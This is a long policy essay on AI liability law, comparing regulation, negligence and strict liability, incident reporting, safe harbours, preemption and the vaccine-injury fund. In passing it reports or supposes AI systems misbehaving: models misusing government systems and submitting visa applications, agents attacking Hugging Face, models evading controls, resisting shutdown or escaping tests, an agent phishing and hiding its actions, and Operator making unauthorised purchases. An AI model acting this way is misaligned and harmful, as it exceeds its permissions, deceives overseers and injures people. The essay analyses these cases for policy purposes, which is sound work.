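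Regulatory capture is harder when there are several enforcers. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing its ordinary duties, and the public could read redacted audit reports. But the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, so they could not write stronger rules if the federal ones proved weak. Its sponsors aim this clause at laws like SB 53 and RAISE. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the clause and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft would have protected employees from retaliation, with double back pay for those who lost their jobs.

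Jurors are harder to influence than regulators because they serve on only one case. But a company that can weaken a regulator may also be able to weaken liability. It can lobby legislators to limit lawsuits, as OpenAI did when it supported the Illinois safe harbour, or settle cases before a court sets a precedent.

### Doing only what the rules require

Once a developer meets a regulatory standard, the standard gives it no reason to improve further. The FRONTIER Act's standard could let the largest developers skip worthwhile precautions, because their assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the model in the $50 billion example brings society $3 billion in benefits. Its expected harm without the testing programme is $1 billion, so it would pass. But the programme would prevent $500 million of that expected harm for $200 million. A court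 that compared the programme's cost with the harm it prevents would find the developer negligent for skipping it.

The under secretary could fix some of this by setting stricter minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A better standard would require developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost. Assessors would find compliance with that standard harder to judge, because they would have to consider precautions the developer had never tried.

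Liability can also push developers to do more than regulation requires, as in Shavell's model of firms that face both. The Great American AI Act draft would have left common-law claims intact, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to everyone. However, negligence, like a regulatory standard, gives developers little reason to take more care than it requires. Strict liability gives them a reason, but only for harm they could pay for.

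### Developers in other countries

Regulators can reach a foreign company that wants access to their market. The EU's rules apply to American developers that offer models in Europe, who must appoint a European representative. The FRONTIER Act would likewise cover any company that trains a large enough model and operates in American or foreign commerce. A Chinese developer that sold its model to American businesses could lose those customers if it ignored an order.

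This threat is much weaker against a developer that gives its weights away. An American official could fine Moonshot AI for releasing a dangerous version of Kimi, but might never collect the money and could not recall the copies. Victims who won a lawsuit would have the same trouble. Governments can do some things that courts cannot do in a damages case. They can bar domestic cloud companies from hosting a model, restrict exports of the chips needed to train the next one, or negotiate common rules with other countries, but none of these would remove a model from an attacker's own computer.

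Strict domestic rules could also send customers to developers abroad. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that Congress could set guardrails without harming America's position in the AI race, and rules limited to the most dangerous models would put fewer sales at risk. But stop orders worry foreign customers even if officials never stop a model those customers rely on. After the White House restricted new models in the summer of 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Politico. A government worried about a kill switch has a reason to choose a model with published weights, which neither American officials nor the model's developer can switch off.

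## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers look for dangers or hide them?

Regulators and courts both rely on what developers learn about their own models, but the threat of lawsuits can give developers a reason to learn less. If a test reveals a danger, victims can use the results to show that the model could have caused their injury. They can also show that the developer knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Victims have much less evidence if the developer never ran the test.

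Ramakrishnan calls tort liability perverse partly for this reason. Bad news about a product already drives away customers, and lawsuits add to the maker's losses. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan writes that AI developers face no such regime, though in Europe the largest models must now undergo testing. The American state laws mostly require disclosure.

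The temptation also matters more for AI because few outsiders could make the same discoveries. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. Former employees of those companies founded many of the leading independent testing groups, which depend on the companies for access to models. University researchers may find a side effect that a drug's maker ignored, but they can't study a model that a developer uses only internally.

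### How the liability rule changes the incentive

In the grid example, $20 million of tests would cut the chance of a $5 billion blackout from 2% to 1%. Suppose victims could trace the blackout to the model 60% of the time if the developer skipped the tests, but every time if it ran them, because the tests leave records. Suppose also that courts treat running the tests as reasonable care, and hold a developer that skipped them liable whenever victims can trace the harm.

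| Rule | Developer's expected cost without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the records don't help victims | $60 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability, if they do | $60 million | $70 million |
| Negligence, if they do | $60 million | $20 million |

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability is worse than negligence in one respect, because it discourages developers from testing their models for dangers. Test records can be used as evidence that a model causes harm, and that evidence costs a developer more under strict liability, where careful conduct is no excuse. The records therefore make the tests unprofitable. Under negligence, a developer runs the tests because it can defend itself by using the records to show that it was careful.

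Negligence gives developers less reason than strict liability does to look for dangers that nobody yet expects them to check for. Suppose a $5 million study could reveal whether a model has a new and dangerous ability. There is a 10% chance that it does. If so, the expected harm is $500 million, and a $100 million fix would remove it. Under strict liability, a developer that doesn't look expects to pay $50 million in damages. Looking would cost $15 million on average, including the fix if the model needs it, so the developer commissions the study. Under negligence, a developer that had no reason to suspect the danger owes nothing, so the study would add an average of $15 million to its costs without reducing the damages it owes.

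Courts can reduce this reward for ignorance by asking what the developer should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. But that court could draw on decades of writing about asbestos disease by doctors and scientists outside the industry. If nearly all the experts on a danger work for AI developers, a court will have little independent knowledge to help it judge what a developer should have known.

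Strict liability doesn't fully remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant either. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would weaken deterrence too much.

### What lawsuits bring into the open

Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation could protect nuclear operators in court and make insurance easier to get. OpenAI has already used this kind of defence in answering the Raine family's lawsuit, pointing to the testing it did before releasing the model. But records protect a developer only if they show that it responded properly to what it found.

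Lawsuits can also expose records that a company wanted to keep secret. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side collects evidence, a company must hand over relevant documents and its employees must answer questions under oath. A lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer forced tobacco companies to produce about 35 million pages, many of which became public after the case settled in 1998. The documents showed that the companies had known far more about addiction and disease than they admitted.

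Tobacco companies also show how lawsuits can suppress research. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Victor DeNoble found in a Philip Morris laboratory that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed the laboratory in 1984. DeNoble later told Congress that managers had worried the results would hurt the company in court. Smokers began suing in 1954, but discovery took more than four decades to reveal the industry's files on a large scale.

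Asbestos companies concealed what they knew for almost as long. In 1935, after workers had begun to sue, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The next year, asbestos companies agreed to fund animal research on the condition that they would decide what to publish. Lawyers for injured workers obtained the president's letters in 1977, after many more people had inhaled the fibres.

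General Motors is a more recent example of both effects. After Brooke Melton died in a 2010 car crash, her family's lawyer hired an engineer, who found that GM had changed the design of a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. GM settled the case in 2013 and began recalling cars the following February. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. A lawyer GM hired to investigate found that some employees had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

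Outsiders learned about the switch through a lawsuit, but the prospect of lawsuits may have helped delay the company in finding the problem itself. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found private litigators played a direct role in starting car recalls, so GM was not an isolated case. In all these industries, however, legal discovery worked after people had been hurt, which makes it a poor way to find a danger that might harm thousands of people the first time it causes any harm.

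Negligence gives victims more reason to investigate a company than strict liability does, because they have to find out what it did wrong. Ramakrishnan reports research suggesting that the damage these investigations do to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it has to pay. He doubts that easier rules for victims would end the investigations, since proof of bad behaviour still leads to larger awards. The suits against OpenAI, for example, include detailed allegations that its leaders overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

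Employees can reveal dangers sooner, but an ordinary injury lawsuit doesn't pay them for doing so. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers from fraud, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. An employee of an AI developer could claim such a reward only if the developer had defrauded the government, for example by lying about safety to win a federal contract.

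### What hospitals learned by admitting mistakes

Hospitals have tested the assumption that admitting a mistake invites a lawsuit. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the claims against it before and after the change.

| Monthly rate per 100,000 patient visits or stays | Before | After |
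|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The hospital's liability costs fell by about 59%. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop. But the results are evidence against the idea that openness must lead to many more lawsuits.

Fear of lawsuits may also explain less of doctors' silence about their errors than doctors often suggest. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where patients sue much less often. The two groups had similar attitudes to disclosing errors and similar experience of doing so. Shame and the difficulty of the conversation would discourage a doctor in either country.

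AI developers have less reason than hospitals to expect that openness will save them money. A hospital deals with patients one at a time and can offer each an apology and a reasonable payment, whereas a developer that admitted causing a blackout might alert millions of victims who would otherwise never have known whom to sue. The Michigan results are a better guide to incidents that harm a few identifiable businesses than to blackouts.

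### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US government created a system for reporting aviation safety problems in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than 2 million reports.

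We can't tell from that total how many reports people would have sent without protection, but Denmark's experience gives some idea. In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential and promised not to punish the mistakes they described. Reports rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the first year. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but the law changed several things at once, and more reports don't prove that flying became safer.

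Both schemes mainly protect individuals from punishment by the authorities, not companies from lawsuits by victims. The public loses little by offering this protection, because a near miss usually leaves nobody to compensate. It would also lose little by protecting a report that an AI model had tried and failed to escape from a test. But developers would need more protection before they volunteered reports about an incident that had caused billions of dollars in damage, and victims would lose far more if the law provided it.

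Protecting reports also doesn't help if staff don't realise that an event should be reported. Congress made hospitals' safety reports confidential in 2005. In 2012, federal inspectors found that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients, mostly because staff didn't think they had to report the rest.

### Making concealment cost more

Ramakrishnan suggests four ways, listed first in the table, that legislators could reward developers for investigating dangers or punish them for failing to. Each applies only after the developer has wrongfully caused harm.

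| Remedy | How a developer could still avoid disclosure or investigation |
|---|---|
| Extra damages for failing to look for harmful incidents or disclose them | Hide the incident so well that nobody sues |
| Extra damages for having no independent evaluators | Hire lenient ones |
| Personal liability for directors and senior executives if the company had no such evaluators before a catastrophe | Hire lenient ones |
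| Extra damages, fines or personal liability after a catastrophe for skipping a precaution that a similar developer used | Hope that no similar developer adopts it |
| Burden of proof on a developer that kept no records | Keep records but avoid revealing tests |
| Compulsory incident reports | Avoid looking for incidents |

Extra damages for concealment have to be large because a developer may never get caught. Suppose disclosing an incident would expose a developer to $100 million in damages, and it has a 10% chance of being caught if it stays silent. Hiding the incident would be more expensive on average only if the developer would owe more than $1 billion in total when caught. As with punitive damages for near misses, that may be more than the developer can pay.

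Rewarding the use of outside evaluators is more practical, because anyone can check whether a developer hired them. Personal liability would give executives something to lose when their company already faces ruin. The rule about rivals' precautions would spread good ideas quickly, but it could make developers less willing to adopt an expensive precaution if they expected every competitor to resist it. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that these changes could fully offset liability's incentives, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate.

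A court could also make a developer with missing records prove that its model did not cause the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. Nobody saw what happened, partly because the motel had not provided a lifeguard, and the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that this failure had not caused the deaths. The legal scholar Margaret Berger went further in 1997, proposing that companies that failed to research their products' risks should be liable without proof that the product had caused an illness.

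In the grid example, shifting the burden of proof would remove the advantage a developer gains under strict liability by skipping the tests. If a developer with no records always lost, its expected damages would rise from $60 million to $100 million, more than the $70 million it would pay with the tests. The law would have to specify which records to keep and include a separate rule for models with published weights.

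Mandatory reporting can reveal incidents before anyone sues. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), the AI Incident Reporting Act proposed in June would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about a serious incident within seven days of discovering it. The act could also cover models that try to get around controls or resist shutdown. But the maximum fine would be about $2 million, which would do little to deter a developer that could save $100 million by staying silent.

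The time limit would also start only when the developer discovered the incident, so a reporting law needs to require developers to monitor models and search old test records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that existing rules don't reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation.

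Finally, legislators could keep the reports out of court. American states once feared that if they listed their most dangerous roads to apply for federal safety money, crash victims would use the lists against them. Congress barred lawyers from using information that governments had collected for these applications, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Victims could still get police reports written for other reasons.

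A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's report to a regulator while leaving its original logs, test results and emails open to discovery. Victims would lose a convenient summary but keep the evidence behind it. If the law protected the logs as well, a developer could make damaging evidence unusable by attaching it to a report.

### The demand for immediate disclosure

In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had misused government and other systems, including by submitting visa applications. After Anthropic reported the incidents, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded immediate disclosure from all AI companies on 9 October. The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), called disclosure "not optional" but named no penalty and did not define what counted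 as an incident or what "immediately" meant.

The force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) says that other governments also pressed Anthropic and OpenAI, at a closed meeting in Singapore, to report faster. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

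A developer facing both this demand and possible lawsuits would probably disclose minor incidents quickly. The State Department processed none of Anthropic's visa applications, so reporting the incident exposed the company to few claims for damages. Staying silent would have been riskier if somebody else had discovered what happened. The government can also harm a company without imposing a formal penalty, as it did when it restricted new models in the summer.

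After a serious incident that nobody had traced to its model, the developer would have much more to lose by reporting, because the victims could use its statement against it in court. Its lawyers would probably advise it to report only the bare facts and to let the lawyers direct the investigation, so that they could argue the findings were confidential. A court may reject that argument. In 2020, a federal court made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a huge data breach, because the bank would have needed the report even if nobody had sued. A cautious developer might respond by asking its investigators to put less in writing.

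By November, the administration was considering legal protection as well as legal threats. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes talks about letting operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes protection for AI companies, so it is unclear whether developers would benefit. Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (2026) reports that a presidential memo in December gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability.

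Leniency can also bring in reports of minor violations rather than serious ones. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that disclosed their own violations, the economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that most disclosures concerned minor matters such as paperwork.

Agencies can promise not to punish a company that reports an attack, but only legislation can stop victims from suing it. The main federal law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Without a new law, if a developer reports an attack to the government in good faith, a victim may quote that report in a lawsuit against the developer.

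## What would a safe harbour buy, and what would it cost?

A safe harbour could reduce a developer's fear that its own safety records will be used as evidence against it. If passing an outside audit protected a developer from lawsuits, it would have less to lose by showing the auditor everything. But victims would lose some or all of their claims. The safe harbour is worthwhile if its conditions prevent more harm than the threat of those claims would have deterred.

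### Four kinds of protection

Complete immunity is the strongest protection, because victims can't win whatever they prove. Under a presumption of reasonable care, victims can still sue for negligence, but the court assumes the developer was careful unless they prove otherwise. Victims already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption matters only if the law requires stronger evidence than usual to overcome it or juries give great weight to a safety certificate. A cap limits how much the developer can owe, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear plants. The weakest protection removes only punitive damages, so victims can still be compensated.

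Each kind affects how much a developer gains from a precaution that the conditions don't require. Suppose a developer has qualified for protection by running the $200 million testing programme, which leaves a 1% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. Its engineers then think of another precaution that would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 0.4%, reducing expected harm by $300 million.

Suppose that if the developer skipped the precaution and the catastrophe happened, victims would normally have a 60% chance of winning. If they won, they would collect $50 billion in compensation and, on average, $5 billion in punitive damages. A developer that took the precaution would owe nothing. The table assumes that the developer can pay.

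| Protection | Expected damages avoided by taking the precaution | Does the developer spend the $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $330 million | Yes |
| No punitive damages | $300 million | Yes |
| Presumption that cuts the victims' chance of winning to 20% | $110 million | Yes |
| Cap of $5 billion on all damages | $30 million | No |
| Complete immunity | Nothing | No |

The cap would have to exceed about $8.3 billion for the precaution to be worth its cost. A presumption of care preserves the incentive to take the precaution as long as victims have at least a 9% chance of overcoming it. Under strict liability, it would have no effect, because care is no defence.

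Protection from punitive damages has little downside in this example, but it would rule out Weil's plan to make developers pay, after smaller accidents, for the risk of uninsurable harm. A developer without enough money to cover the damages from a catastrophe would then never be charged for risking one.

### The case for trading protection for safety

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensed private regulators. These regulators would certify developers that met their safety standards and audit them every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by people who misused their models, but would lose that immunity if they broke the regulator's rules or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

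The immunity would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI could still be liable for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but not if a customer used its models to attack a power grid.

Ball objects that under tort law, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first standards for it, in whatever order cases reached them. He also expects victims to sue the richest company rather than the most culpable one. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus carelessly and harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

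More fundamentally, Ball thinks courts can't sensibly limit a developer's responsibility for misuse. Almost any wrong requires intelligence, he argues, so a company that sells intelligence could foresee almost any misuse. He points out that nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. But frontier developers, unlike telephone companies, test their products for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack infrastructure. A court could hold developers responsible for the dangers they tested for, or should have tested for, without making them pay for every crime committed with their models.

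The argument about uncertainty is stronger. In the earlier example based on the work of Kolstad and colleagues, a developer unsure what a court would demand did nothing, because doing nothing had the lowest expected cost, about $286 million. If running the $200 million programme brought complete immunity, the developer would run it, because its total cost would then be only $200 million.

A safe harbour can also lead developers to take more care than a court would require. Suppose courts wrongly hold a quarter of careful developers liable. A developer that has run the programme then still expects to pay $125 million in damages, a quarter of 1% of $50 billion. It would spend up to that much on extra precautions if doing so guaranteed protection from liability.

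But immunity is worth less to a company with fewer assets to lose. A developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe expects to lose at most $100 million in court, so it wouldn't spend $200 million to escape lawsuits. The scheme would therefore attract the rich developers that liability already deters, leaving the poorer ones undeterred.

Ball's own view of catastrophic risk adds to this difficulty. In his 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme harms, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such costs. If he is right, immunity would weaken deterrence of catastrophes only slightly. But managers who ignore the threat of a ruinous judgment would also give up little to remove it, so they would join the safe harbour mainly to avoid lawsuits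 over smaller harms.

Ball would accept weaker versions. The immunity could stop at $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that limit, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would keep more of the threat of liability for catastrophes while still giving developers relief from ordinary claims. OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 as its head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

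### How California kept the certifiers and dropped the shield

California's SB 813 began as a version of this exchange. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. The law firm Pillsbury describes an early version that gave certified developers an affirmative defence, which they would have to raise and prove. By May 2025, the bill instead contained a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

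The presumption would have applied to claims for personal injury or property damage if the model had a certificate when the injury happened. But the bill changed greatly before it became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions, and the final summary includes no protection from lawsuits.

The law keeps a process for recognising independent organisations that assess AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, though the state has until 2028 to set up the selection process. The software trade group BSA welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state safety commission and made clear that developers don't have to hire an assessor.

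Developers therefore have no duty to seek an assessment and no guaranteed legal reward for passing one. They may still want one to reassure customers or to show a jury as evidence of care. Legislators preserved victims' claims but dropped the main incentive in Ball's plan.

### Protection in return for disclosure

Some bills require developers only to publish information. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that it would protect companies that publish specifications of how a model should behave and model cards, which describe the model's abilities and limits. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

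Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that the protection covers only errors a model makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use it in their work. The professional then becomes responsible for them. A developer would lose the protection if it stopped updating its documents or acted recklessly or fraudulently.

This makes some sense for a doctor who can read the documents, check a model's diagnosis and insure against an ordinary malpractice claim, but less sense when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose an engineer relies on a model's faulty advice about a power grid's control software and causes a $5 billion blackout. If the Act applied, liability would move from the developer to the engineer, even though only the developer would have any chance of paying.

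Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), offered a broader shield and required very little in return. A developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a summary of its test results. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security, and no outsider had to check it. A developer could skip these steps for a model it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

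The bill's text covered fewer disasters than the first press reports suggested. The harm had to reach the bill's threshold for casualties or damage and happen in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer in the grid example would probably have had no protection if an attacker directed the model, but could have had it if the model acted on its own. Yet victims have one of their best negligence claims in that second case, because the developer can't blame a criminal.

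Because the shield began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, a worse disaster could have cost the developer less. If each life is valued at $10 million, a careless developer whose model escaped and killed 99 people could owe $990 million, but would owe nothing if the model killed 100. Ball's weaker version instead reduces protection as the harm grows.

The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) history shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, after it had missed several deadlines. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the shield, writing in testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". OpenAI said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had said nothing about that provision, although the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative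 of OpenAI".

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois thus secured stronger checks than SB 3444 would have provided in exchange for immunity. Legislators elsewhere have less reason to limit victims' claims in exchange for audits if they can require audits by law.

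### What happens when the conditions are wrong

A safe harbour, like a regulatory standard, can leave developers with little reason to do more than it requires. Legislators would be granting protection while researchers were still learning which precautions work, so the conditions could omit worthwhile ones.

Haykel illustrates the problem using Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI released in early 2025. OpenAI had built in safeguards to stop Operator from making purchases without permission, but it spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs. The loss was trivial, but the failure shows that even a leading developer can approve safeguards that don't work, and an outside certifier might have approved Operator's too.

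An audit can also go out of date. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, agents will be able to complete tasks eight times as long by the next annual audit. A certifier could require a new review whenever a developer's models gained a dangerous ability, but someone would first have to detect that ability.

Certifiers need customers, so competition between them could also weaken standards. Suppose one certifier requires the $200 million programme, while another accepts $50 million of work that leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. If both certificates give complete immunity, the developer saves $150 million by choosing the lenient certifier, and society bears another $500 million of expected harm.

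Ball's answer is to let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every developer that the certifier covers would then lose immunity, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency. He also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff may come from the AI industry.

The strength of this threat depends on whether revocation applies to the catastrophe that prompted it. If it does, a developer that chose the lenient certifier would lose its immunity and face $1 billion in expected damages. It would prefer the strict certifier if it thought the government would revoke the lenient one's licence after more than 15% of catastrophes. If revocation affects only later harm, the developer would keep its immunity for that catastrophe and might soon obtain a new certificate from another certifier.

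The government would also have to recognise a bad certifier. Haykel doubts that California's attorney general, who would have overseen certifiers under the 2025 version of SB 813, could have acquired the technical knowledge to do so. Even with evidence against a certifier, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

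A safe harbour seems most defensible as a presumption that victims can rebut, with no protection for a developer that ignored a danger its certifier missed. That would still make the law more predictable, but it would give developers less incentive to seek certification, so legislators might have to make it compulsory.

### Preemption as immunity without conditions

Congress could also protect developers by barring state lawsuits, since tort law is mostly state law. If it put nothing in their place, developers would be immune without meeting any conditions. A careless company would then receive the same protection as a careful one, and the $200 million testing programme would not reduce what a developer owed in damages.

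In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, supported a moratorium. In Weil's summary, Frazier argued that conflicting state liability rules would hold back innovation and burden small developers most, because each company would have to follow dozens of laws. He also thought judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that it was too early to rely on tort law while norms about AI were still forming.

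Weil replies that liability creates less of a patchwork than regulation does. A negligence claim in every state requires proof of duty, breach, causation and damages. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm its model causes whatever procedures it followed, so it doesn't have to follow a different set in each state. The company therefore has the same basic reason in every state to make its model safe.

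He defends SB 358, a Rhode Island bill he helped design, with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. If neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have foreseen this, the bill would make the model's developer liable. Under current law, the victims might have to identify a precaution that would have stopped the agent, which may be impossible.

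State negligence laws vary more than Weil's reply suggests. Haykel counts four states, plus the District of Columbia, where victims who are even slightly at fault for their own injury receive nothing. Twelve states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's fault, and 33 deny it once that fault reaches about half. These differences could decide a dispute between a developer and a careless user, but they would rarely affect a claim over someone killed in a blackout, because the victim did nothing to cause it.

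Frazier's concern about conflicting rules is a good reason for Congress to write one national liability rule, and Weil accepts there is a case for this. The concern is a weaker reason to remove state liability before Congress has agreed on a replacement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to take the moratorium out of the budget bill.

Congress can combine preemption with federal duties, as some of its drafts do for state AI rules, but those duties have to address the same danger as the claims they replace. In June 2026, Transformer reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would pair some preemption with protections for children and against deepfakes. Those protections would give a developer no reason to test whether its model could attack a power grid.

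### What vaccine makers received, and what they gave

The main American precedent for replacing lawsuits with another system is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The Supreme Court described its origins in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). People filed only nine product liability suits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

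Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

The Act created a fund that pays injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. If a published table lists the injury and symptoms begin within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the injured person has to prove the cause. Awards for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it protects against, funds the programme.

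Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. If they reject its decision, the Act still restricts what they can claim, using three of the protections compared above:

| Protection | How the Act applies it |
|---|---|
| Immunity | Victims can't claim that a safer design would have avoided a side effect, as the Court confirmed in *Bruesewitz* |
| Presumption | Courts presume that warnings were adequate if the manufacturer followed federal rules, but victims can rebut this with strong evidence |
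| No punitive damages | This protects manufacturers that followed federal rules, unless they committed fraud or withheld safety information |

The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases.

Supply recovered too. Manufacturers stayed in the market and introduced vaccines against several more childhood diseases. But liability was not the only threat to supply. Between 2000 and 2002, the United States ran short of vaccines against eight of eleven childhood diseases, partly because companies had production problems or stopped making some products.

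Vaccines also became safer in important ways after manufacturers gained protection. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the older one for American infants in the 1990s, though Japan had used such vaccines since 1981. In 2000, American health officials switched their recommendation from the oral polio vaccine, which had been paralysing about eight people a year, to an injected one that couldn't cause polio. A rotavirus vaccine left the market in 1999, about a year after its approval, when doctors' reports linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction.

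Public bodies played a large part in these changes. The Food and Drug Administration had to approve the new vaccines, federal advisers chose which ones to recommend, and a national reporting system revealed the rotavirus problem. Safety can therefore improve without the threat of design lawsuits when regulators are active, but this history doesn't show that the immunity caused the improvement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, warned that nobody would make manufacturers update their designs as science advanced.

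An AI safe harbour based on disclosure would give developers immunity like that of vaccine makers, but without the accompanying safeguards. Vaccine makers must prove a product's safety in clinical trials before selling it, while no American law requires equivalent proof from frontier AI developers. The vaccine tax also gives manufacturers no reason to reduce side effects, because it depends on the number of diseases a dose prevents rather than the vaccine's safety record. A flat charge on AI models would likewise give developers no reason to make them safer.

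The vaccine programme's fund suits a steady flow of individual injuries. A single $50 billion catastrophe would cost about nine times what the programme has paid out in its history, so a similar fund for AI would need government backing.

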